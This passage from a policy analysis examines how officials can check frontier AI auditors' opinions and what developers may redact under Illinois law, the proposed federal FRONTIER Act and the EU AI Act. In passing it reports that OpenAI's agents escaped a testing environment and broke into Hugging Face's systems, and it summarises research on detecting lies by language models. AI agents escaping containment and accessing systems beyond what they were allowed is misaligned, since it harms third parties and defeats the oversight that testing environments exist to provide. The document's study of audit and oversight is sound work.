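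Brundage and colleagues consider the costs very uncertain. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies.

A reviewer can use the levels to decide what counts as an auditor's mistake. If a company hid a training run, an AAL-1 auditor who missed it did nothing wrong, since auditors at that level take the company's account largely on trust, but an AAL-3 auditor who missed a major run probably made a mistake. If an opinion doesn't state its level, an official may spend weeks establishing that it left out something it was never meant to cover.

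Neither the Illinois law nor the July text requires auditors to state a level, so the reader has to infer one from the description of methods. The Under Secretary could fix this for IVOs by regulation, because the bill has that office set minimum requirements for assessments. But a level describes access and effort. A careless AAL-2 audit may well be worth less than a good AAL-1 audit, so somebody still has to check the quality of the work.

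### Reading the report

The cheapest check is a *desk review*, in which officials read the report and compare it with what else the government knows. This can expose missing sections, conclusions that don't follow from the findings, undeclared conflicts of interest and methods too weak to support the claims based on them. The review requires someone who knows the statute and someone who has run model tests, and probably takes them a few days per report.

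Illinois officials will have some information to compare with an auditor's opinion. Developers must send the state a summary of their assessments of risk from internal use of their models, by default every three months. They must also report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and the law protects employees in safety roles who report violations. If an employee tells the state that engineers used a model before anyone tested it, and the auditor reported full compliance, officials have a discrepancy to investigate.

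Incident reports will help less than one might expect, because state laws define incidents narrowly. Illinois counts the theft of a model, or loss of control over one, as a critical safety incident only if somebody dies or is injured. California's SB 53, which is in force, is similarly narrow. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) points out that the law did not require OpenAI to report when its agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The July text of the FRONTIER Act drops the death-or-injury condition for theft and loss of control.

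A desk review cannot catch an omission in a report that is otherwise consistent. An official who reads that an auditor examined "test records for the developer's models" cannot tell that there were twelve models but only eleven records. The Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, which administers the law, and the state attorney general may also be reading redacted copies. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) finds no provision giving any state body an explicit right to the unredacted report.

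### Questioning the auditor

The official could ask the auditor how many models the company trained, how many records the auditor requested and how many arrived. An auditor who left a missing record out of the report would have to lie to keep it hidden, and many people who will omit an awkward fact won't lie when asked directly. Asking is also the quickest way to learn why an auditor judged two late tests immaterial.

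Phoning an auditor takes little effort, but the official has to recognise an evasive technical answer, which takes nearly as much expertise as doing the audit. Auditors can also answer only from what the developer let them see. Goyal and colleagues recount that after the Hugging Face break-in, three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating seven questions agreed in advance, but could not query the main model involved. However candid they were, those researchers could not have told an official how that model behaved under their own tests.

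The Illinois law gives neither the agency nor the attorney general an express power to question an auditor. It also lets developers impose confidentiality requirements, which might stop an auditor from answering voluntarily. The July text contains no express power to question auditors either, but a firm that needs a federal licence has an obvious reason to answer the Under Secretary's questions.

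### Opening the working papers

An inspector with the working papers can see whether the evidence supports the opinion. In the running example, the inspector would find twelve records on the auditor's request list but only eleven in the log of documents received. The papers can also reveal tests that the auditor planned but never ran, or a finding that was in the draft but not the final version. Inspectors of financial auditors work largely this way.

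An auditor's papers don't protect against a developer that gave the auditor false records, because the papers will include those records. An inspector also needs the auditor to have kept papers, and Illinois lets a developer restrict note-taking, forbid the auditor to copy, keep or remove materials, and insist that all reading happen on its premises. The July text allows the same restrictions in the annual compliance audit. An auditor who read eleven records on a company laptop, with a ban on copying, might have only a page of notes to show an inspector a year later.

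Brundage and colleagues want auditors to record their procedures, evidence and reasoning well enough for another auditor or an oversight body to reproduce the work. An auditor probably could not do that under a complete ban on copying. The developer could instead keep a sealed set of everything the auditor saw, while the auditor kept a digital fingerprint of each file. The fingerprints would show whether any file had later been changed, without revealing its contents. Neither the Illinois law nor the July text requires this.

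The proposed federal rules for IVOs are much stronger. The developer's security protocols would have to be reasonable and narrowly tailored. The IVO and the developer would each have to keep the unredacted report and its supporting materials for at least five years and show them to the Under Secretary or the US attorney general on request. This power would apply only to very large developers, not to those that undergo only the compliance audit.

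Illinois law exempts an auditor's working papers from public-records requests "to the extent" that they come into the state's possession, so the drafters evidently expected that some would. But the law gives no official the power to demand them. The attorney general could probably obtain them through ordinary legal discovery after suing a developer, although they would be more useful for deciding whether to sue.

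### Repeating the auditor's tests

*Re-performance* means repeating some or all of the auditor's tests to see whether the results match. It can expose invented results, scoring errors and selective reporting of favourable runs. The reviewer needs the same version of the model, the same test questions, enough computing power and people who can run the tests. If the original test was too easy to bring out a dangerous ability, the repeat will miss it too.

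A model's responses to the same request vary, so two honestly conducted runs of a test rarely match exactly. Suppose an auditor reports that a model gave usable help with a cyberattack in 2 of 100 attempts, and the official's repeat finds 6 in 100. If the true rate were 4% both times, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in five, so the official could not reasonably accuse the auditor of anything. If the counts were instead 20 and 60 in 1,000 attempts each, chance would no longer be a plausible explanation. A power to repeat tests is therefore of little use if the developer limits the reviewer to a few hundred queries.

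Goyal and colleagues tried to measure how much different kinds of access help an auditor. In one experiment, they trained 1,500 small classifiers, which are programs that sort inputs into categories, and simulated a dishonest developer. The developer reported either a classifier's real response to a query or its response to a different input, and an auditing program had to tell which. They varied the auditing program's size, how many queries it could make and how far inside the classifier it could look. Access to the inside was decisive, and access to the layers nearest the input helped most.

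The other experiments had different results. More queries and more computing power mattered more than inside access for estimating how unequally a classifier treated two groups of people. For detecting lies by four large language models, the first level of access to the models' internal layers was crucial, but deeper access added little.

If these results carry over to frontier models, an official who trusts the developer but doubts the auditor's arithmetic can re-examine the opinion with black-box access and many queries, while one who suspects the developer of feeding testers doctored responses needs access to the model's internals. The results may not carry over neatly, because the classifiers in the manipulation experiment were tiny by comparison. They are also lower bounds on what an audit can achieve, since a better method might do more with the same resources.

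Under the July text, the Under Secretary could order an extra assessment at any time to "reproduce or validate" an IVO's findings. This is the clearest provision for re-performance in any of the American texts, and Illinois has no such power. But a private IVO would again do the testing. The bill doesn't bar the IVO whose findings are in doubt from repeating its own tests, and if the order goes to the developer, the bill doesn't clearly stop the developer from choosing the IVO. The Under Secretary should want a different IVO each time, which is possible only if more than one exists.

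### When the model has changed before the review ends

A developer can alter a model's behaviour without retraining it, for example by loosening the filter that blocks dangerous requests or by connecting the model to a new tool. Brundage and colleagues warn that an auditor's accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They want each opinion to specify the model version, safety settings and form of release it covers, and to lapse automatically when any of these changes materially. There is no agreement yet on how large a change must be to count as material.

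Reviews are slow compared with how quickly developers change their systems. Say an auditor finishes testing in March and reports in April. An official reads the report in May, asks for the auditor's papers, and arranges to repeat a test in July. By then the developer has changed the model's filter twice. If the July result is worse, the auditor may have made a mistake in March, or the model may have become more dangerous since.

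The official could distinguish between these explanations by testing a preserved copy of the March model with its March settings. The Illinois law requires developers to keep the report, and the July text also requires them to keep the supporting materials, but neither expressly requires them to keep a copy of the model. Testing a preserved copy would show only whether the auditor was right in March. It would not show whether the public is safe in July, which a regulator with few staff will often, sensibly, care about more.

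### A fresh evaluation by government

In a fresh evaluation, officials ignore the auditor's tests and design their own. They might find an ability that nobody had looked for, or show that the auditor's method was poor. Re-performance cannot do either. Officials may also know things that a private auditor does not. Third Way notes that some agencies hold classified information that could be relevant to whether a model is safe to release.

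Testing a model doesn't reveal whether staff followed the release procedure or whether the company is running a riskier model internally. Brundage and colleagues call the second problem *portfolio blindness*: an auditor examines the best-behaved system, and readers assume it represents the whole company. A government team can make the same mistake. A fresh evaluation would also need about as much expert time as an audit, and governments have trouble hiring those experts.

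The European Union has the strongest powers here, and they are in force. Article 91 of the AI Act lets the Commission request the documents a developer must keep and any other information needed to assess compliance (Springlex, *Article 91 Power to request documentation and information*, 2024). If that information is insufficient, Article 92 lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate the model after consulting the board of member states' representatives. The office can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from the Act's panel of scientific experts (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 92 Power to Conduct Evaluations*).

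The European Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model, and it can request access to the model through an API or other technical means, including source code (summarised in the Commission's *Article 92*). The request must state its legal basis, its reasons, a deadline and the fines for failing to provide access (Blue Note Logic's *Power to conduct evaluations* reproduces the clause). The power took effect on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 92*, so the Commission has had little time to use it.

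These articles do not mention an auditor's working papers, because the EU does not delegate the supervision of general-purpose models to private auditors. If a developer relied on an outside assessor's opinion of a model, the Commission could test the model itself and could probably get the assessor's report from the developer. It would have more trouble finding out why the assessor reached a wrong conclusion.

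The American and British testing bodies, CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute, have more experience but less legal authority. Neither Congress nor Parliament has given them the power to compel access, so if a developer stops cooperating, they may be able to test only the public version of its model. Neither body has a statutory role in checking a private auditor's opinion.

| Public body | Auditor's report | Working papers | Testing the model | Status |
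|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Probably, through the developer | No express power | Yes, including through experts it appoints | In force |
| Illinois agency and attorney general | Redacted copy | No express power | No express power | Enacted; audits start in 2028 |
| US Under Secretary for AI Security | Yes, for IVO reports | Yes, for IVOs | Can order an IVO to do it | Proposed |
| CAISI | By agreement | By agreement | By agreement | No power to compel |
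| UK AI Security Institute | By agreement | By agreement | By agreement | No power to compel |

California has no compulsory audit opinion to re-examine, but it has the same difficulty checking developers' own claims. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how to implement SB 53, describes a system in which government bodies check what companies tell them. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group ARI, objects that the law provides no systematic way to do this and leaves enforcement dependent on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. ARI seems right about the lack of routine checks, and the Carnegie report itself concludes that California needs a stronger system for evaluation and assessment.

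### What follows from disagreement

If an official concludes after a review that the auditor was wrong, the mildest consequence is a correction, which under the July text would come in the IVO's seven-day supplemental report. The developer then has seven days to respond to the IVO, the IVO has seven more to judge the response, and both documents must reach the Under Secretary within 21 days of the developer's receiving the supplemental report. But this process starts only when the IVO changes its mind. An Under Secretary who disagrees with the opinion can order another assessment but has no express power to amend the opinion or attach a warning to it.

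Illinois has no correction procedure. A wrong opinion could stay on a developer's website until the next annual audit.

The fines in the Illinois law and the federal bill apply to developers that commit a breach, not to their auditors. In Illinois, the attorney general can sue a developer that failed to follow its own framework, whatever its auditor concluded. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The law covers companies with annual revenue above $500 million, so a first fine would be at most 0.2% of a year's revenue. The federal bill would allow fines of up to $1 million for each day that a violation continued.

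An IVO that determines that a model's safeguards fall short in a way that poses an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, whether or not the developer agreed. An auditor that softened its opinion is unlikely to make that referral. A second IVO brought in to repeat the work would have the same duty, which is another reason to use a different firm.

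The Secretary could then issue an emergency order under section 8 of the bill, suspending or restricting the development, release or internal use of the model. The timetable is tight:

- A provisional order takes effect as soon as the developer receives it and lasts at most 45 days. The Secretary must normally give notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too close.
- The developer has ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary has 30 days from the request to decide.
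- A final order lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it, with a new finding each time.

The Secretary can issue a final order only while the provisional one is in effect. If a developer requests a hearing on day ten and the Secretary takes the full 30 days, five days remain to issue the final order. After that, the Secretary can't issue another provisional order on the same facts. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and a wilful violator could go to prison for up to ten years.

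To issue an order, the Secretary needs evidence that the model poses a present or impending risk of a disaster that would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. Showing that an IVO's papers are worthless removes a reason to think the model safe, but doesn't show that it is dangerous. Evidence of danger would have to come from repeating the audit or evaluating the model afresh, and the bill gives the Secretary no express right to test the model. At a hearing, the Secretary would bear the burden of proof.

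Unless the Secretary decides otherwise, an order would cover modified versions of the model and any later model trained in substantial part on its outputs, so a developer could not avoid the order by adjusting the weights and renaming the model.

Section 8 would also be the only lawful way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That limit may matter because, according to ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, the Trump administration already regularly prevents releases on unspecified criteria. Third Way also describes a standing government veto as the status quo. Both groups are arguing for a new system, so their accounts of the existing one deserve some caution. If they are right, developers already face a stronger sanction than any in the enacted state laws, without knowing which finding would trigger it.

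### How much inspection deters a bad opinion

Inspection can also improve opinions that nobody inspects, because an auditor doesn't know in advance which ones officials will choose. Let *f* be the share of audits that officials inspect, *d* the probability that an inspection detects a bad one, and *L* what the auditor loses if caught. Let *g* be what the auditor gains from shading an opinion in the client's favour, such as the profit on next year's contract. An auditor who cares only about money will shade the opinion unless

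*f* × *d* × *L* > *g*.

If officials inspect one audit in ten and detect 60% of the bad ones they inspect, an auditor who issues a bad audit has a 6% chance of being caught. To deter the auditor, the loss from being caught must exceed the gain divided by 0.06, or about 17 times the gain. For a contract worth $2 million in profit, that is about $33 million. A small audit firm may not have that much to lose, and raising the penalty beyond what the firm can lose adds no deterrence.

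Frontier AI has far fewer developers than most industries, and with only five or six, officials could inspect every audit. Then *f* is 1, the chance of detection rises to 60%, and the loss needs to be only about 1.7 times the gain, or $3.3 million in the example. Losing a licence, or even a couple of clients, might be enough. Five fresh evaluations at AAL-1 depth would cost about $1.5 million to $3 million a year on Brundage and colleagues' rough figures, though staffing them would be harder than funding them.

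Officials could waste this advantage by inspecting everything superficially. If a desk review catches only 6% of bad opinions, reading all the reports deters as much as properly inspecting a tenth of them. With so few audits, it probably makes sense to read every report, examine the working papers for every audit, and repeat a few tests without letting the auditor predict which ones.

A small market makes full inspection possible, but it also makes officials reluctant to revoke a licence. If auditors believe that officials will act on only one detected case in four, the chance of punishment falls from 60% to 15%, and the loss needed to deter them rises from 1.7 to nearly 7 times the gain. Illinois law sets no penalty for an auditor who gives a bad opinion, so *L* is mostly damage to the auditor's reputation, and customers can punish the auditor only if they hear about the bad opinion.

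The value of *d* is also lower for adequacy assessments, which are harder to prove wrong, so the same inspection will deter less shading in them than in compliance audits. If the developer has kept the decisive evidence from both the auditor and the inspector, *d* is zero for that failure, and no penalty on the auditor is large enough to deter shading.

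## What may be withheld from the public and from the government

The developer may be able to *redact* an auditor's finding, which means removing it from the copy that the public reads, the copy that officials read, or both. If a description of a security hole is published, anyone who wants to exploit it can read it, but if it is given only to a regulator, a few officials see it. A good reason for withholding something from the public therefore usually doesn't justify withholding it from the government, unless the government can't keep it secure.

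### Illinois

Under the enacted Illinois law, as published by the Illinois General Assembly, the developer must publish a high-level summary of the audit report and a copy "with appropriate redactions" within 30 days of receiving the report. By the same deadline, it must send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. A separate clause gives both offices access to the report on request, also "with redactions". Law firms' summaries differ on whether the state receives the report automatically or only on request, but the text provides for both.

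So a request gains officials very little. At best, it might get them a copy with fewer redactions, because the law never defines "appropriate" but does list the permitted grounds for redaction elsewhere. A developer may redact what is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws, and the developer decides what is necessary. It must describe "the character and justification" of each redaction in the published version, but only as far as the concern behind the redaction allows, so a reader may learn only that a paragraph was removed for cybersecurity reasons.

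The developer must keep the full audit report for as long as a frontier model is deployed, plus five years, but no official has an express right to demand it. The attorney general can sue a developer that fails to publish or transmit, in the Illinois General Assembly's words, "a compliant document", and a report with unnecessary redactions is arguably not compliant. A judge in such a suit could read the full text. But the attorney general's office would first have to suspect that a redaction was improper without having seen the redacted passage.

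The law contains another check on redactions, perhaps by accident. The annual audit covers compliance with the whole section of the Act containing the redaction rules, and the auditor is entitled to unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the Act. Next year's auditor should therefore examine whether this year's redactions were necessary. If the auditor reports that they weren't, the developer would struggle to find a lawful ground for redacting that finding. But this check comes a year late, and the auditor may be the same firm and want to be hired for a third year.

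An individual auditor who thinks a developer has hidden a violation can also report it to the government. An existing federal statute protects people from trade-secret liability if they disclose a trade secret to a government official in confidence, solely to report a suspected violation of law. It doesn't clearly protect them from a breach-of-contract claim, and it doesn't cover reports of a dangerous weakness that breaks no law.

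The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and the audit requirement a year later, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). In the meantime, developers will have to publish a transparency report with each new model under the same redaction rules, which should show how freely they redact.

### Compliance audits under the FRONTIER Act

The proposed federal bill has separate redaction rules for the annual compliance audit and for IVO reports. In the July text posted online by Rep. Trahan's office, the audit rules in section 4(c) resemble those of Illinois. The developer would publish a redacted report and send it to the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, the US attorney general and any state attorneys general who have opted in. The two federal officials could also request access, but only to a redacted report.

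Under section 4(f), however, a developer that redacts anything it publishes under section 4 must send the Under Secretary "an unredacted copy of the publication". The audit report is one of those publications, so on a literal reading the developer seems to have to send the Under Secretary the whole report.

A developer's lawyer would object that this makes the earlier clauses pointless, since the Under Secretary wouldn't need a redacted copy, or a right to request one, if the full text were coming anyway. Courts do try to give every clause some effect and often let a specific rule prevail over a general one.

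The bill's rules for IVO reports weaken this objection. Under section 5, an IVO sends its full report to the Under Secretary, and the developer must later send the same official a redacted copy. The sponsors evidently accepted that one official would have both, and an official needs both to check the redactions. The right to request a redacted audit report would also still be useful to the attorney general, whom the rule on unredacted copies does not mention. The better reading is therefore that the Under Secretary would receive the full compliance audit and the attorney general only the redacted one.

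The Under Secretary could confirm this by regulation, or the sponsors could fix the wording. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Rep. Trahan's rewrite would add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build new models, so she is already revising this part of the bill. Any version will face a divided government next year. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring expects this to make the scope and timing of new AI laws uncertain.

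The July text gives developers broader grounds for redacting a compliance audit than Illinois does. It omits the word "necessary" and adds a developer's "risk-prevention mechanisms" to the list of things a redaction may protect. Almost everything in a safety audit concerns such mechanisms. If an auditor found that a filter lets through one dangerous request in five, the developer could plausibly redact the finding from the public copy on that ground alone.

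### IVO reports under the FRONTIER Act

Section 5(m) covers redactions only from the "public version" of an IVO report, so it doesn't permit any from the government's copy. The grounds for redaction are much the same, with personal information added, but the developer may remove only what is "reasonably necessary" to protect those interests. It may also leave out a confidential annex. The public version must describe and justify anything left out.

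It is less clear whether state attorneys general may see the full text. One clause lets them opt in to receive the IVO's reports, but another has the developer send them the redacted version, and only the federal officials have an express right to see the full text.

Any of these officials, apparently including the Under Secretary, can ask the Under Secretary to review a cut they consider too broad. The Under Secretary must decide within 30 days whether the cut was lawful, and may read the full report in private. The bill gives the Under Secretary no express power to restore the text. But a developer that publishes an improperly redacted report breaches its duty to publish, so the attorney general could seek an injunction and a fine. Neither the IVO nor anyone outside government can ask for a review, and the bill has no review procedure for compliance audits.

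### The European Union

The EU's AI Act, which is in force, requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation and give it to the European Commission's AI Office on request. For the riskiest models, the documentation includes detailed test results. Developers must publish a summary of their training data but need not publish the rest of the documentation.

Developers that sign the safety chapter of the voluntary code of practice also promise to send the AI Office a *model report* by the time they release a model. The report sets out the risks they identified, the tests they ran and their reasons for releasing the model. They may redact it only where national security law requires. This exception could matter a great deal, because nearly all the leading developers outside China are American, and US law might forbid them to tell the AI Office what their models can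 do with weapons designs.

Under the code, the public gets only a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. The developer may omit anything that would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information, and it need not list or explain what it omits.

A model report is also the developer's own account rather than an auditor's. Signatories add any available reports from outside evaluators to it, but only as far as existing confidentiality agreements allow. A developer with a strict agreement might therefore leave out an evaluator's report, and the AI Office would then have to demand it under the Act.

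Article 78 of the Act requires officials who receive information to protect trade secrets, including source code, as well as security interests and the integrity of inspections and legal proceedings. They may request only what is strictly necessary, and must delete it when they no longer need it. Deletion reduces the harm from a later break-in but makes it harder to establish, years afterwards, what an official knew.

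| | Illinois audit | FRONTIER Act compliance audit | FRONTIER Act IVO report | EU model report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Enacted; audits from 2028 | Proposed | Proposed | Voluntary code |
| Who cuts the public copy | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Main grounds | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security | The same, plus risk-prevention mechanisms | The same, plus risk-prevention mechanisms and privacy | Effectiveness of safeguards, commercial sensitivity |
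| Published reason for cuts | Yes, as far as the concern allows | Yes | Yes | Not required |
| Government's copy | Redacted | Probably full, for the Under Secretary | Full | Full, unless national security law requires cuts |
| Retention | While a model is deployed, plus 5 years | While a model is deployed, plus 5 years | At least 5 years | Supporting documentation for at least 10 years after release |
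| Who can demand the full text | No official, expressly | Probably the Under Secretary | Under Secretary and US attorney general | AI Office |

### One invented finding in three versions

The following finding is invented. It concerns a model's weights, which a thief could use to run the model without the developer's safeguards. The auditor's full report reads:

> The framework limits access to the weights of unreleased models to 40 named staff. From 3 March, three file servers accepted any employee's password, and 212 people could copy the weights. Security staff reported this on 21 March, but a vice-president postponed the repair until after the release on 12 May. Engineers repaired two servers on 19 May, but the third still has not been repaired. The access logs for April are missing, so we cannot say whether anybody made a copy.

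Anyone who reads this knows that the company broke its promise, that a senior manager chose to leave the hole open, and that somebody should close the third server today.

Illinois law would let the developer send the state the same text that it publishes. Suppose that it is more generous and sends officials this version:

> The framework limits access to the weights of unreleased models to 40 named staff. From 3 March, (cut: cybersecurity) 212 people could copy the weights. Security staff reported this on 21 March. (Cut: trade secret.) Engineers repaired (cut: cybersecurity) on 19 May. (Cut: cybersecurity.) The access logs for April are missing, so we cannot say whether anybody made a copy.

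An official can still tell from this that 172 more people could access the weights than the framework allowed, and that the first repair came 59 days after the warning. The release date is public, so the official can also see that the repair came a week after the launch, and may suspect that the company put the launch first. But the official can't see who made that decision, and a busy one would probably conclude that engineers had fixed the vulnerability. A more careful reader might reason that a fixed vulnerability needs little protection, and ask why the developer needed to cut a whole sentence on cybersecurity grounds immediately after the repair.

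The public version reads:

> The framework limits access to the weights of unreleased models to (cut: cybersecurity). (Cut: cybersecurity.) Engineers repaired (cut: cybersecurity) on 19 May. (Cut: cybersecurity.)

A customer who reads the redacted finding can tell that something went wrong with access to the weights and that engineers repaired something. The failure might have exposed the weights to one extra person for an afternoon. The remaining text is all true, but the customer will probably be reassured by it, while a thief will have learned that the company's access controls are worth investigating.

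Only some of these cuts have a good security reason. The password fault and the open server are worth hiding until engineers fix the server. The number 212 wouldn't help a thief, and a vice-president's decision to delay a repair isn't a trade secret in any ordinary sense. If a licensed IVO had written the finding under the proposed federal rules, the Under Secretary would have received the full version on the same day as the developer.

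### What happens to a secret once government holds it

Developers may fear that a journalist will use a public-records request to obtain whatever they give to an official. The enacted Illinois law exempts from such requests any unredacted audit report the state holds, along with the auditor's papers, incident reports and assessments of risk from internal use. This removes one of the main reasons for giving the state a redacted report, but the law does not require developers to hand over an unredacted one.

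The same list appears to contain a drafting error. It exempts employees' reports made under section 30 of the Act, but the whistleblower rules are in section 20. Section 30 provides only that the Act's duties add to those in other laws. Other exemptions may well protect a whistleblower, but legislators should correct the reference before anyone has to rely on it.

The proposed federal bill exempts IVO reports and supporting materials that reach the Under Secretary from public disclosure, but it doesn't exempt compliance audits. To withhold those audits, the Under Secretary would have to rely on the general exemption for trade secrets and confidential commercial information. The Supreme Court read that exemption broadly in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), holding that it covers information that a business customarily and actually keeps private and gives to the government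 under an assurance of privacy. The exemption would probably protect most of what a developer cuts, though the developer couldn't be certain in advance.

Even the IVO exemption may have a technical flaw. A statute enacted since 2009 can create an exemption from the Freedom of Information Act only if it cites a particular paragraph of that Act, and the July text cites only the section. A court might overlook this, but the sponsors could remove the doubt by citing the paragraph.

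An exemption under the Freedom of Information Act lets an agency refuse a public records request. The Act gives agencies no authority to withhold anything from Congress, however, and a judge can order an agency to produce exempt documents in a lawsuit. It is a crime for federal employees to disclose trade secrets without authority, which probably deters most of them.

Hackers are a more serious worry. In January 2024, hackers broke into a system at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency that held American chemical plants' assessments of their own security weaknesses. The agency found no evidence that the hackers had taken anything, but warned the companies that the hackers might have had access to the assessments. A file describing unrepaired weaknesses at every frontier developer would be an even more attractive target. Officials could reduce the danger by reading the most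 sensitive passages at the developer's offices, as auditors often do, and keeping only a note of what they read.

The government can also withhold information from the auditor and the public. The July text of the FRONTIER Act would require the Secretary of Commerce to publish final emergency orders but not provisional ones, so a model could be suspended for up to 45 days without any official announcement. Congress would receive notice within three days.

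Rep. Gottheimer's proposed American AI Security Act would increase the number of secret findings. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers would have to give the National Security Agency access to covered models before release, along with information about their training and safety tests. Gottheimer argues that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace such reviews. He is probably right about the clearances, but without them private auditors might never learn what the agency had found, and could sign a favourable opinion on a model that the agency already knew to be dangerous.

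### The case for secrecy

The invented finding shows the most obvious reason for redaction. If the developer published the full text, anyone with an employee's password would know that one server was still open. Some weaknesses in AI models are worse, because a trick that gets past one model's refusals often works on other companies' models too. The audited developer may have fixed its own model before its competitors have even heard of the problem.

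Test materials also need protection. If an auditor publishes the questions it uses to test whether a model can help make a pathogen, developers can train their models to do well on them, and the auditor would then need new questions every year. The questions themselves may teach readers something dangerous.

Confidentiality may also make reports more candid. Engineers will probably tell an auditor less if they expect to be quoted in the press, and auditors who expect a lawsuit will soften their wording. This is a reason to withhold interview notes, but a weak reason to withhold conclusions, especially from a regulator, which needs a candid report more than anyone.

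### The case against

The person who decides what to cut works for the company that the findings embarrass. Even an honest person who has to decide quickly whether a paragraph might help an attacker will tend to cut it, because almost any safeguard failure has some connection with security and nobody gets into trouble for cutting too much.

Governments have misused security claims in the same way. After an American B-29 bomber crashed in 1948, the widows of three civilians on board sued and asked for the accident report. The Air Force claimed the report contained military secrets, and in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953) the Supreme Court accepted the claim without reading it. The report, made public decades later, described poor maintenance and contained little that looked secret. The families tried to reopen the case and lost, because a court thought even ordinary details about the aircraft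 might have been sensitive in 1953. The justices could have settled whether the report contained secrets at the time by reading it.

Over-redaction also protects bad auditors. If the developer removes the description of a lapse, customers, investors and rival auditors can't tell that the auditor judged a serious lapse to be minor. In Illinois, officials may not be able to tell either. Exposure is the main deterrent to bad auditing there, and the developer, as the auditor's client, controls how much is exposed.

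On balance, the case for secrecy justifies many cuts to the public copy, most of them temporary, but very few to the government's copy. Illinois has the weakest rule on this.

### Remedies

Most good reasons for withholding a passage are temporary. A description of an unsecured server, for example, is dangerous only until engineers secure it. A law could require the developer to publish each withheld passage once it has fixed the problem or after a fixed period, whichever comes first. Software researchers already work roughly this way. Google's Project Zero, which looks for flaws in other companies' products, normally gives those companies 90 days to issue a fix before it publishes the details. Under a related rule, American inspectors of accounting firms keep some criticisms secret while the firm has time to correct them.

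Neither the Illinois law nor the July text sets an end date for redactions. The closest thing to an end date is in a federal provision for models released confidentially for security reasons. The developer could delay publishing the transparency report until a wider release if it had already sent the report to the Under Secretary.

A fixed period works less well for AI models than for file servers, because there may be no known way to repair a model that users can persuade to answer requests it should refuse. Publication after 90 days could then do serious harm. An official should be able to extend the period, but developers would have a strong incentive to call their most embarrassing weaknesses unrepairable. The official would therefore need the full text of the finding to judge the request.

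The public could still learn how severe a finding is while the details stay secret. The auditor could give each finding a severity rating and state whether the developer had repaired it, and the law could forbid the developer to remove either. For the invented finding, the entry might read "access to model weights: severe, partly repaired". A customer would learn far more from this entry than from the redacted paragraph, and a thief would learn only a little more. Publishing the rating would give the developer a stronger motive to argue with the auditor about it, but fixed definitions would help the auditor resist. For example, the scale could define any unauthorised access to an unreleased model's weights as severe, which would leave little to negotiate.

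A developer can also mislead readers by removing only passages that look unimportant, as the sentence about the repair on 19 May shows. The auditor has read the whole report, so it is well placed to notice. It could examine the public version and sign a statement on whether the cuts change the impression a reader would get. Developers have already published outside reviews with passages missing, so the need is real.

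The proposed federal rules come close to requiring a signed statement about the redacted public version, but the lead assessor's certificate that nothing material is missing covers only the full report. If that certificate stays in the public version, readers will see a promise of completeness attached to an incomplete text. A second signed statement for the public version would probably take a few hours' work. It would have to address whether each redaction had a lawful ground as well as whether the redactions mislead, because a fully redacted page can lack a lawful ground without misleading anyone. The auditor would still want next year's contract, so the statement would be more credible if an official sometimes checked it.

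The bill's July text has the Under Secretary review redactions, but only in IVO reports and only when the Under Secretary or another official requests it. With five or six very large developers and two reports a year from each, there would be about a dozen reports a year. One lawyer and one security engineer could read every redacted passage without waiting for a request. The bill could also let the IVO request a review, since the IVO is the only party outside the company and the government that knows what is missing.

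The Under Secretary may not be the best person to approve cuts, because an official who licensed the IVO, or who read about the open server in May and did nothing, also has something to hide. An inspector general or a judge would have less reason to approve cuts that hide mistakes.

If a reviewer orders publication of a real trade secret, the government could owe the company compensation. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a case about pesticide data, the Supreme Court held that disclosure could be a taking of property if the company had submitted the data under a statutory promise of confidentiality, but not if the law already allowed the government to disclose the data when the company submitted it. Legislators who want a power to restore redacted text should therefore enact it before the first reports arrive.

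Illinois has until January 2028 to do this. Its legislators would first have to give officials access to the full report, which they could do by deleting the references to redactions from the clause on requests. The law already exempts that report from public-records disclosure.

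## What outside reviews of frontier developers have published and held back

Nobody has yet carried out a statutory audit of a frontier developer, and the first are due in Illinois in 2028. The closest evidence comes from reviews that developers have agreed to. METR, a nonprofit that studies whether people could lose control of AI systems, has carried out many of these voluntary reviews and usually describes the terms it worked under.

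According to METR's *Featured Research*, the organisation accepts no compensation for its risk assessments. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access and tokens, the units companies use to measure model use. METR therefore has no fee to lose by criticising a developer, but it still depends on the developer for future access.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic argues in published risk reports that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. METR reviews how well Anthropic's evidence supports that argument, without building a separate case. For the first review, in October 2025, Anthropic supplied redacted and unredacted drafts, and METR obtained further evidence in writing and in conversation. METR (2025) found the redactions justified on balance.

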